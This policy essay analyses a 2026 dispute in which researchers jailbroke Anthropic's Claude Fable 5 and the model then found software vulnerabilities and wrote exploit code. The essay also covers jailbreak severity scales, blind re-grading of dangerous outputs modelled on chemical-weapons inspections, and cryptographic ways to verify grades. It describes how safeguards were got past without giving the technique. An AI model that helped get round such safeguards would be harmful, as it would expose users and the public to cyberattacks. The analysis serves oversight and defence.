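Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations, for defending their software against hackers.

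On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its own researchers. The researchers had found a way past the safeguards of Fable 5, known as a "jailbreak". The model had then identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources on both sides, reported that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that President Trump approved the decision to act.

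On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or giving any "foreign person" access. Because of the deemed-export rule, the order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

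Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5 again. Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, reported that the permission covered foreign employees of both the institutions and Anthropic, but left the controls on Fable 5 in place. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) quotes a 30 June letter in which Lutnick told Anthropic that neither model needed a licence any longer. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

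### Two accounts of the same Friday

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, released on the night of the order, said that Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. without specific details of the security concern, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. A source at the company told Axios that officials had phoned at 1 p.m. and given Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, mentioning only a "national security threat".

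David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Anthropic had refused a reasonable request to fix or withdraw the model. An unnamed official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw it. Another unnamed source on the government's side told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the problem as isolated, and that the government would not have issued the order if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

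| Question | Anthropic's side | The government's side | Other public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the government accepted the launch? | Officials knew the date and did not object, or even approved | Anthropic should have waited for a new review process | The process was voluntary and did not yet exist |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | It had 90 minutes and no details | It turned down a reasonable request after hours of talks | Fable 5 stayed online until after the order arrived |
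| Did the government explain itself? | The letter had no specifics, and the evidence was verbal | The letter named a risk of use by foreign military intelligence | Reporters who saw the letter quoted no technical finding |
| Was the output dangerous? | Weaker models could produce the same thing | The Mythos models posed a threat that others did not | One outside expert, chosen by Anthropic, read the report and agreed with the company |

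Both sides' claims about the launch come mostly from unnamed people. A source close to the company told Axios that the government did not object, while a person close to the company made the stronger claim to Reuters that the government had approved the release. Officials complained that Anthropic had ignored Executive Order 14409, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. But Trump had signed that order only a week before the launch, and the government had not yet set up the body that might have reviewed the model.

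The two accounts of Friday are easier to reconcile. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, and the company did so only after it received a legal order. Politico also reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw the model voluntarily (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Whether the refusal was unreasonable depends on what the officials told the company. If they went through Amazon's findings during those hours of talks, Anthropic's complaint about the lack of detail is much weaker. If they said only that there was a threat, they were asking Anthropic to take their word for it and recall a product with hundreds of millions of users. No record of the conversations is public.

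In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi argued that there had been no real jailbreak, but that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down anyway. He thinks the government needs the power to demand this and deserves some deference if it claims an emergency, but that somebody has to examine the evidence afterward. This order seems reasonable because a serious attack, unlike a takedown, can't be undone. But it works only if the examination follows quickly and somebody other than the accuser can take part.

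### What Lutnick's letter explained

Bloomberg and Reuters both obtained the 12 June letter but described it differently. Bloomberg reported in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that he did give a reason, writing that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

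Both descriptions can be accurate. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on two legal powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence. Lutnick had to name that risk to use the second power, but he apparently did not say what Fable 5 had done to create it.

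Anthropic could tell from the letter which legal powers the government was using, but not which output the company had to explain. Even the legal basis was unclear. Mayer Brown pointed out that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology and had previously advised that remote use of software is not an export. The firm found no precedent for using a fear about particular countries to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. One of Anthropic's customers sued over the order within two weeks.

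### Who had read the Amazon report?

Neither the directive nor the Amazon report was public when Anthropic switched the models off. Reporters had the directive within days and quoted its main demand, though the Commerce Department does not appear to have published it. The Amazon report still does not seem to be public. In June, the hosts of a security podcast were already asking why, according to the notes for Security Conversations' *Katie Moussouris on the Anthropic Export-Control Mess*. When Fable 5 came back, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, praised the new safeguards in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* but did not release or describe the report.

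Anthropic was in a better position than the developer in the invented case, who has only three numbers and a rule, because it had a report. But it could say only that it believed this report was the basis for the directive. Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak, but *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, refers to reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model. If the other companies that called officials had their own findings, Anthropic may have rebutted only part of the case against it. The callers may equally have been repeating what they had heard from Amazon.

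The public descriptions of the output also differ. Mayer Brown, summarising press coverage, described a method that gave access to the model's unrestricted hacking abilities, such as finding previously unknown vulnerabilities and writing working attacks. Anthropic described a small number of minor, known vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who had read the report, said the researchers had used software with known flaws as well as new code in which they had planted flaws. An expert would grade the output much higher based on the first description than on the other two, and outsiders have no text they can check to settle the matter.

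### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic defended itself mainly by giving the tasks in the Amazon report to other models, and it published the results on 30 June. It said that many less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also said that every model it tested could match Fable 5 on the single demonstration of an exploit. It named eight, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5.

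Anthropic's test checked the finding but was not a re-grading, because the testers knew what the government thought and obtained new outputs from other models instead of scoring Fable 5's output again. Their comparison concerns uplift, which is how much the output adds to what an attacker could already do. If anyone can get the same help from a model already on sale, Fable 5's output adds little, even if it is accurate and complete. Anthropic did not deny that Fable 5 had produced the output, or that the researchers had got past a safeguard.

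If the results are right, they are strong evidence that these outputs did not justify an emergency order. But Anthropic produced the results and had an interest in the outcome. It had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, at a valuation above $900 billion, and its best models were offline. Its 30 June account didn't say how many attempts each model needed or how much help the testers gave. A model that finds a flaw once in 50 tries "could" find it, but it would be less useful to an attacker than one that finds it every time. Anyone could test the other companies' models, but repeating the tests properly would require the code from the unpublished report.

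The tasks were also too easy to address the government's larger worry. A test that every model passes can't show which model is the most capable, or what else the jailbreak might have unlocked in Fable 5. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model, is better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. An administration official told Axios that the government treated other models differently because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. The government may have been judging the failure of safeguards that kept the public from using Mythos's capabilities, while Anthropic was judging the text that the jailbreak produced.

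Anthropic's reply was that the barrier includes a wide safety margin. Its classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers, deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless. The company sorts jailbreaks by how far they get:

- A minor jailbreak reaches only the margin, or sometimes ambiguous behaviour just beyond it.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour.
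- A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

Anthropic classified every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor and said that nobody had found a universal one. The distinction is useful because getting past a safeguard does not make the resulting text dangerous. But Anthropic both set the boundaries between categories and decided where the Amazon finding fell. After Fable 5's return, it published a detailed list of what its classifiers are designed to block, so outsiders can at least argue about the boundaries.

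Thezvi proposed an experiment that would test the government's worry more directly. It would use real, unpatched software in which Mythos had found an exploitable flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not find. One group of testers would attack the software using Fable 5 and the reported technique, and another would use the weaker models. Neither group would know where the flaw was. If the first group did no better, the jailbreak had provided no uplift. He expected that result. No public account shows that anyone ran the experiment. It would need tight security because a success would produce a working attack on software that people use.

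By 30 June Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This partly supports the officials who had asked for a fix, but the work took more than two weeks and does not show that Anthropic could have done it in a single Friday afternoon. The company also admitted that the new classifier interrupted more harmless programming work. Moussouris had predicted this kind of problem, warning that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

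### Who checked Anthropic's answer?

Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, appears to be the only outside expert who read the Amazon report during the dispute. She says so herself in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, where she concludes that Fable 5 had only done what defenders need a model to do. She was well placed to judge both the output and the order because she sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department and had helped renegotiate international export controls on hacking tools.

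But Anthropic had picked her and given her the report. She told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). An unnamed source told Axios that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's choice might have helped bring on the export controls (cited in Kahn, 2026). Her politics have no bearing on whether the vulnerabilities were minor, but the government was unlikely to accept a grade from a reviewer Anthropic had chosen. Her review also wasn't blind, since she knew what Anthropic thought of the report.

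About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking for the controls to be lifted. They argued that other models, including Chinese ones, could review code for flaws similarly. Moussouris, who also signed, acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the Amazon report. The letter is useful evidence about what other models can do, which many of the signers would know from daily work, but it provides almost no evidence about the disputed output. The signers also wrote that the Mythos-class models were not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of Mythos 5.

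The directive meant fewer people could check the finding. Until 26 June, Anthropic's foreign staff needed a licence to use either model. Anthropic said this covered all its foreign employees, although the regulations normally exempt permanent residents. A foreign engineer could still have run the tests on Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, which the directive did not cover, but could not lawfully have repeated the original finding on Fable 5 without a licence. It is not known how much this slowed the company's reply.

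The order also shut out the UK's AI Security Institute, which, according to Anthropic, had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The institute had relevant experience and did not answer to the US government or to Anthropic. Prime Minister Keir Starmer asked for an exemption for British nationals and companies and did not get one, according to press reports that thezvi quoted. A US official called exempting any other country "completely illogical".

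That left the US government's own testing centre, then called CAISI. Anthropic reported on 30 June that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Only Anthropic has given this account. CAISI was no longer publishing its reports, so readers cannot see its results or wording.

Even if Anthropic reported the verdict fairly, it covered the safeguards in general and did not address whether the Amazon output was dangerous or whether CAISI had repeated the comparison with weaker models. If the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, the government has to explain why it needed the directive. CAISI was hardly neutral, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the directive.

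Lutnick never publicly withdrew the original finding. In his letter of 26 June, quoted in *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model* (Gold, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic had worked with the government to address the models' risks and that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for trusted partners. When he lifted the remaining controls, he wrote on X that the two sides had been ensuring the model's "alignment" with US interests. These statements are consistent with either a real danger that Anthropic had fixed or a weak finding that the government preferred to drop quietly.

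### A scale for the next dispute

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Without one, developers can't tell which reports to handle first, and governments have no common standard for when to act. Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a scale based on four criteria:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
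- Breadth: how many different kinds of attack the same technique helps with.
- Ease of weaponization: how little human effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily someone could obtain the technique.

Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets, while ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how soon the jailbreak could cause real-world trouble. A technique that gives experts new abilities but takes weeks of skilled work would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

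The Amazon finding would have been hard to score. Capability gain would be very low if Anthropic's comparison was right. Ease of weaponization is less clear, because a technique that works on the first or second try scores high under Anthropic's definition, but Moussouris said the researchers had to do several further steps by hand. Discoverability changed during the dispute. Few people outside the companies involved would have known the technique on 11 June, but the press described it within days, so two careful graders working a week apart could have given it different scores.

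The capability gain from an output also shrinks over time as cheaper models become able to produce the same output. Graders would need to agree on a date for the comparison and on a list of tools, which Anthropic chose in June.

The scale has since gone through at least two versions. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft with five levels of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to SecurityBrief UK. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum proposed version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework in November. It resembles CVSS, the system that security teams use to rate software vulnerabilities. Graders give four scores from 0 to 3, and the score for capability gain sets the minimum and maximum overall rating. The Forum invited comments until 21 December.

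With that floor and ceiling, a developer that proves the capability gain is low can keep the whole rating low, however easy the technique is to find and use. This is sensible, because a simple trick that gives attackers nothing new does little harm. But it also means the rating depends mainly on capability gain, which is probably what experts agree on least. Anthropic proposed using the scores to decide how it responds to new jailbreaks, so a developer could still end up grading a finding made against it.

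## Can a second panel be given the evidence?

Apparently only one outside expert read the Amazon report on Fable 5 during the dispute, and Anthropic had chosen her. The direct remedy is to let a few more people, invited by someone other than the accuser or the accused, read the evidence under strict controls. Chemical weapons inspectors have rules for doing this with samples of suspected poison.

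### How chemical inspectors get a second opinion

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the treaty that bans chemical weapons. When its inspectors suspect that a factory has made such a weapon, they need a result that both the accused state and its rivals will find hard to dismiss.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, representatives of the state or the factory normally take the sample while inspectors watch. Inspectors analyse it on the spot if they can, and the state's representatives may be present. If the inspectors need outside analysis, at least two laboratories designated by the OPCW must examine the sample. The state's written comments go into the final report as an annex, and inspectors who disagree with their colleagues may attach their own observations.

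The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a guide for American factories, explains that inspectors divide a sample into eight portions. They use two on site and reserve four for outside laboratories. The inspected state keeps one, and the two sides hold the last one jointly. A state that disputes the result can therefore have its own chemists test the same material.

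To be designated, a laboratory needs outside accreditation and must normally take an OPCW proficiency test every year, in which chemists identify unknown chemicals. Its last three grades must include at least two As and nothing below a B. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries as of March 2026, including two each in the United States, Russia and China and one in Iran. Four of the 29 were suspended, and the OPCW sends no real samples to suspended laboratories.

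In the latest test, which the OPCW (2026) ran from October 2025 to March 2026, a South Korean laboratory prepared the samples and a Spanish one helped evaluate the answers. Of the 25 laboratories competing for a grade, 12 got an A for identifying all seven chemicals with adequate data. Eight got a B, three a C and two a D. A Hungarian laboratory named all seven chemicals but got a D because its data were insufficient for each one. The OPCW publishes each laboratory's grade, and any laboratory that made errors must explain them before it can enter the next test.

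The OPCW finds out when a designated laboratory's work falls below standard and stops sending it evidence. That is a better argument for the system than the claim in the OPCW Scientific Advisory Board's *Response to the Director-General's Request to the Scientific Advisory Board* (2016) that designated laboratories' findings "will always be scientifically accurate". This claim is too strong, since designated laboratories in India, Japan, Poland and Romania have each scored at least one C or D since 2024.

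An exercise in early 2003 tested the whole chain, according to the OPCW's *Off-Site Sample-Handling Exercise* (2003). A laboratory in Singapore prepared a sample, which the exercise leader split, sealed and sent to the OPCW's own laboratory in the Netherlands. Staff there locked it in an archive that nobody could enter alone, and later checked the seals and weights. They then packed three containers, each with three vials that looked alike:

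- the real sample
- a control, to which they had added a known chemical
- a blank, which contained no chemical on the treaty's lists.

Laboratories in Britain, South Africa and the United States each received one container. All three identified the chemical in the control, reported nothing in the blank and found the same listed chemical in the real sample. The blank would have exposed a chemist who expected a weapon and so reported one in every vial.

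One laboratory also reported a second listed chemical in the real sample, but detected it only after concentrating the liquid. Even a measurement can depend on how thoroughly the chemist tests the sample, so the laboratories need to agree in advance on the smallest trace that counts.

The OPCW publishes how good each laboratory is, but it now keeps secret which laboratories work on which case. A government unhappy with a result therefore can't tell which laboratory to blame.

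National law can still narrow the choice of laboratories. The Bureau of Industry and Security notes that US law forbids sending samples from American sites to laboratories abroad. Both second opinions on an American factory would therefore have to come from American laboratories. The two designated American laboratories belong to the Army and the Energy Department.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, does more of the analysis itself. *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* reports, using older figures, that the agency's laboratory in Seibersdorf, Austria, analysed nearly all samples of nuclear material. The laboratory could handle no more than 20% of the environmental samples, such as cloth wipes from surfaces inside a plant. A network of 25 laboratories, in 12 member states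 and at the European Commission, analysed the rest.

*Bulk Analysis of International Atomic Energy Agency Environmental Samples* describes how samples go first to Seibersdorf, where staff screen them and prepare them for distribution. The IAEA replaces their identifying details with a code. Outside laboratories do much of the measuring, but the IAEA's own analysts judge the results by comparing them with what the state has declared. A second panel grading an AI's answer would need to share in the judging, because that is the part that most needs a second opinion.

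### What carries over to an AI's answer

Text is easier to share than a chemical because every panel can read an identical copy, and the copy doesn't spoil. The OPCW Scientific Advisory Board estimated that some chemicals in the OPCW's store might break down within weeks or months.

But perfect copying is also the main danger. The OPCW must account for every portion of a sample and recover whatever the laboratories don't use, so missing material should be noticed. A reader can photograph a page and leave it intact, and nobody can take back what a reader remembers. A grader may also learn more than a chemist, because the output may contain instructions, whereas identifying a nerve agent doesn't teach a chemist how to make it.

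The laboratories also have an easier question to answer. They compare a sample with the OPCW's database, which covers about 5,000 compounds, and report whether a listed chemical is present. No such database exists for uplift, so two panels may both read an answer correctly and still disagree about how much it would help a beginner.

It is also harder to give an accused developer an equivalent of the inspected state's portion. The state already had the chemical, so it learns no secret by keeping some. The developer could receive the answer, but the question and answer together might reveal what a government knows about a weapon.

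Finally, the chemical laboratories work under a treaty that countries accepted before any accusation arose. No treaty entitles foreign experts to read the output of an American company's model, so each new reader would need whatever clearance or export licence the law requires.

### A blind re-grading, step by step

Much of the chemical procedure still works for AI outputs if a custodian whom neither side controls takes the OPCW's role. A re-grading could run like this:

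1. The custodian saves the exact answer, the question, the rubric and the first grades. A digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, shows later that nobody has tampered with it. The custodian then seals the first grades.
2. The custodian mixes the disputed answer with controls, some harmless and some that earlier panels firmly agreed were dangerous.
3. The custodian removes the developer's name, the model's name and anything else that shows where an answer came from.
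4. New graders, with no stake in the result, receive the same rubric and the same description of the user they should imagine.
5. Each grader works alone, scores accuracy, completeness, novelty and uplift separately, and writes down reasons.
6. The custodian opens the first grades, compares them with the new ones and publishes the results without the outputs.

The controls show whether graders can tell dangerous answers from harmless ones. If the experts in the invented case had also given a 3 to a harmless answer, outsiders would have good reason to distrust them. The harmless controls should cover the same subject as the disputed answer and be about as long, or graders will easily pick out the disputed one. Suitable controls might repeat textbook material or contain a mistake that makes the plan fail.

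Dangerous controls are harder to use, because each one gives the graders more hazardous text to read. A few of them are also weak evidence that a grader is reliable, since a grader who misses one dangerous answer in three would still catch all six in a set about 9% of the time. The OPCW's approach is better here because it builds up a laboratory's record over several tests. A standing group of graders could take regular tests made from answers they were already allowed to see, and a real case would then need only one or two dangerous controls.

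Graders may still recognise the developer when its name is hidden. Models have recognisable habits of phrasing, and an expert who follows the news may guess which answer caused the dispute. Rewriting the text would disguise it better, but might change the details that the graders have to judge. Instead, the custodian could ask graders afterwards to guess which answer was disputed and who made the model. If they guess much better than chance, that should be published with the result.

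Getting the graders' reasons is worth the extra work because, as with the Hungarian laboratory, a right answer without evidence is hard to rely on. For example, if the first panel thought a passage was new but a later grader names the book it came from, the custodian can check the book.

In the invented case, the published result might show that five graders from three employers scored 20 answers separately and that all five recognised the controls. It might also include their agreement statistics and their uplift scores for the disputed answer, which were 3, 3, 2, 1 and 3. These average 2.4, below the threshold of 3, so the original verdict would be overturned. The custodian should be more careful about publishing accuracy scores, which could help an attacker.

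The parties also need to agree beforehand on what happens if the panels disagree. Otherwise the accuser can cite the first panel, the developer can cite the second, and each can find a reason to prefer its panel.

### Could research centres do the checking?

An organisation would have to employ cleared graders and keep the outputs secure. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026), Mingyan Liu proposes using federally funded research and development centres for a related job. Universities or nonprofits usually run these centres for the US government. Liu names four that already do cybersecurity or AI work: centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

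The proposal, published in full in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), concerns the classified hacking benchmark under Executive Order 14409. The agencies named in the order would still write the benchmark. When a developer volunteered a model, the Defense Department would assign it to a centre, and the developer would give the centre access directly. The centre would test the model on isolated computers and keep full logs. For each standard, it would report "exceeds threshold", "undetermined" or "does not exceed threshold", along with its methods and the model's limitations. The Director of the NSA would then decide.

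Liu roughly estimates a cost of $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year afterwards, with 15 to 30 evaluations a year to begin with. At that rate, each evaluation after the first year would cost between $0.7 million and $3.3 million.

There is a strong case that the centres are independent of developers, because their agreements with the government limit outside work and the companies whose models they test would not pay them. The centres also have secure buildings and cleared staff, which most universities lack.

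Their independence from the government is much weaker. Agencies with duties under the order sponsor all four centres, and the centres must "fully disclose their activities to their sponsoring agency". The Defense Department would assign and pay for the work, and it includes the NSA, which makes the final decision. Liu concedes that the centres are "not perfectly insulated" but considers them a significant improvement on letting the body that sets the standard also do the checking.

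That seems right for honest mistakes. A centre that found a broken test would have good reason to report it, and the Director could ignore the report only by overruling a written finding. Government funding doesn't make experts obedient, as the Energy Department's dissent over the aluminium tubes showed. But a centre that repeatedly embarrassed its sponsor might worry about its next contract, and the plan doesn't require anyone to publish the centre's findings. As Hickok points out, the order doesn't even require an unclassified summary for Congress.

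The plan would also produce only one technical assessment of each model, which is not a re-grading. But because the centre would keep full logs, a second centre could score the same record without seeing the first result, ideally one that answers to a different department. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new research centre to support the Commerce Department. That centre could offer a second opinion on an NSA finding, but would be a poor choice if Commerce were the accuser, as it was in the Fable 5 dispute.

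All these centres would still depend on the US government for money. The OPCW's laboratories depend on their governments as well, but those governments are often rivals. A foreign state accused of crossing a red line would have little reason to accept a verdict from two American centres.

### Is another reader worth the risk?

Every new reader might leak the answer. If each one has the same chance p of doing so, and they act independently, the chance that at least one of n readers leaks it is:

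chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Nobody has published a good estimate of p for readers of dangerous AI outputs. The table uses an assumed value of 1% and shows the risk alongside the gain in reliability from averaging more graders' scores.

| Readers | Chance of at least one leak | Reliability if graders agree as little as the psychiatrists | Reliability in the invented middle case |
|---|---|---|---|
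| 1 | 1.0% | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 5.9% | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| 11 | 10.5% | 0.80 | 0.92 |

Each added reader raises the risk by about the same amount but improves reliability less than the one before. With graders like the psychiatrists, going from three readers to six adds about 3 percentage points of risk and raises reliability by 0.17. Going from six to 11 adds more risk and raises reliability by only 0.11. If graders agree as well as the FUSE experts did, extra readers improve reliability very little.

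The earlier example of two panels helps compare a leak with an error. An accuser who acted on all 180 of the first panel's flags would be wrong half the time. An independent second panel would let nine false accusations stand and wrongly clear nine dangerous answers, so wrong verdicts would fall to 10% of the 180.

If that panel has three members, it raises the chance that a given answer leaks by about 2.9 percentage points. Only half of the flagged answers would do harm if they leaked, so the added risk of a harmful leak is about 1.4 points. The panel is therefore worth having unless a harmful leak is more than about 28 times as bad as a wrong verdict. (This counts a false accusation and a missed danger as equally bad, which they may not be.)

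If the second panel copies the first panel's grades half the time, wrong verdicts fall only to 30%, and the break-even point drops to about 14. If it always copies them, the extra readers add risk but no benefit. An organiser who can't keep the first grades hidden may therefore do better not to convene a second panel.

The severity of a leak can outweigh every other consideration. If an answer might help someone kill thousands of people, leaking it could easily be 1,000 times as bad as a wrong verdict about one company. A second panel of three would then be worthwhile only if each member's chance of leaking the answer were below about 0.03%.

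Letting people read the answer only on site could reduce that chance. The organiser can keep the answer on a computer with no network connection, ban phones and have two people present whenever anyone opens the file. If this cut the risk to 0.1% per reader, the chance of a leak among 11 readers would be about 1.1%, roughly the same as for one reader at the original rate. The precautions work best for long, exact instructions, which are hard to memorise, and do little to contain a dangerous idea that fits in a sentence.

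Choosing specialists who could already have written the answer also helps, because they learn little from it. A beginner's teacher or a librarian may judge uplift and novelty better, but could learn a lot from the answer. If all the graders use one insecure server, a single break-in exposes the answer even if there are only a few graders.

A leak also does less damage if the material is already public, but the two sides in the invented case disagree about whether it is. The developer, who thinks the answer is in the library, will see little harm in 11 readers, while the accuser will think even three are too many. An organiser could start with one specialist librarian, reading on site, who looks only for published sources. If the librarian finds the whole answer in one ordinary textbook, the organiser can safely admit a larger panel. If not, three new graders could read the answer next, and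 the organiser would add more only if they disagreed.

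## Can a grade be checked without new readers?

For the most dangerous answers, even three new graders may be too many. Several methods let outsiders check part of a grade without anyone new reading the answer. Most come from cryptography. Arms control experts have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s, which is how inspectors can confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead without learning its design.

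| Method | What an outsider can confirm | What the outsider must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-ins: graders judge invented examples | They give the expected verdicts on those examples | The examples resemble the real answer, and the expected verdicts are right |
| Commitments: the accuser publishes a code computed from each file | Nobody has changed the files since | The files were genuine and complete to begin with |
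| Sealed computation: a protected computer runs an agreed grading program | That program gave that score to that file | The hardware, any uninspected code, and the program's judgement |
| Matching: an instrument shows only whether two objects are alike | The objects match within agreed limits | The reference object is genuine |

### Testing with stand-ins

In 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains nuclear weapons, built a classifier that sorts nuclear conversations with Claude into concerning and benign. Neither could show the other its best evidence, because the agency's knowledge was classified, much of it presumably as Restricted Data, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations.

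NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate possible weapons work from talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency controlled the list but did not classify it, so Anthropic's staff could build the classifier from it.

To test the classifier, Anthropic used examples from NNSA to generate synthetic prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*) and ran them through it. Anthropic sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the expected labels. The two then refined the classifier and repeated the cycle. The re-grading wasn't blind, since NNSA received the classifier's verdicts along with the prompts.

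The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the 300 prompts were harmful and only about 80 were benign. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of benign conversations would still have about a 9% chance of raising no false alarms on 80 of them. Real users' conversations about nuclear topics are presumably benign far more often, so even a low false-alarm rate could produce many mistaken flags.

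When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic found that a second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's testers, who didn't know it was running.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, has objected that such tests prove little if the model never saw sensitive nuclear data. A model with no secrets to reveal will look safe even if the testers ask poor questions. The objection is a good one against the year of testing but weaker against the classifier, which judges what a conversation is about. NNSA could use its classified knowledge to choose the indicators even if Claude had no such knowledge. But the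 agency presumably left its most secret indicators off the list it gave a private company, so the classifier may miss a conversation that only a weapons designer would recognise as dangerous.

Stand-ins could also test human graders, much as harmless controls do in a blind re-grading. But even if the three experts in the invented case graded 20 public answers sensibly, outsiders couldn't tell whether the experts had understood the secret one.

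### Fixing the record in advance

An accuser can also lock in the evidence in advance with a digital fingerprint, as a custodian would in a blind re-grading. A public formula called a hash function computes this fingerprint, a short code, from the file. With the widely used function SHA-256, "hello" gives a code that starts with 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that starts with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 code.

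On the day the experts finish, the accuser could publish separate hashes of the answer, the rubric and each score sheet. If somebody later changed a score from 2 to 3, the altered sheet would no longer match its published hash.

Short files need extra protection because an outsider can guess them. Three scores from 0 to 4 have only 125 possible combinations, so a computer could quickly hash them all to find the match. The accuser therefore adds a long random number to each file before hashing it, and keeps the number secret. Cryptographers call the result a commitment. To open it, the accuser reveals the file and the random number, and anyone who has both can recompute the hash. With separate commitments, the accuser could open the rubric to the public and the score sheets to the developer, but the answer only to a cleared judge.

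Commitments can also discourage graders from copying one another. If each expert commits to a score before seeing the others' scores, none can change it afterwards without being noticed, though they may have talked beforehand.

Countries that distrust each other may also distrust each other's hash functions. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), which describes a prototype for tracking warheads under a treaty, deals with this by combining hash functions, including the Russian standard GOST.

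A commitment doesn't show what happened before the accuser made it. The accuser could have edited or invented the answer. It could also have hired four panels, committed to all their grades and revealed only the harshest. Requiring the accuser to announce each panel before it starts would prevent some of this, if someone could enforce the rule.

### Answer keys that nobody can read

Hashmarks, a proposal from 2023, uses hashes to let anyone score a model on dangerous questions without publishing the answers:

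1. Experts write questions and answers, hash the answers and send both to an auditor.
2. The auditor passes the questions to the other experts, who send back hashes of their own answers.
3. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered, or on which their hashes differ.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions with the hashed answers.
5. A developer puts the questions to its model, hashes the replies and counts the matches.

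The auditor can check that the experts agree without reading an answer. But the method works only for answers that are hard to guess and have a single correct wording. It fails for yes-or-no questions, because an attacker can hash both words. If the answer is a common chemical, the attacker can work through a list of names. The proposal uses a deliberately slow hash function, and at one setting each guess takes about a minute on one processor core. Trying 500 chemicals would take a little over eight hours at that rate, or much less on many cores. An attacker could also ask a language model which names to try first.

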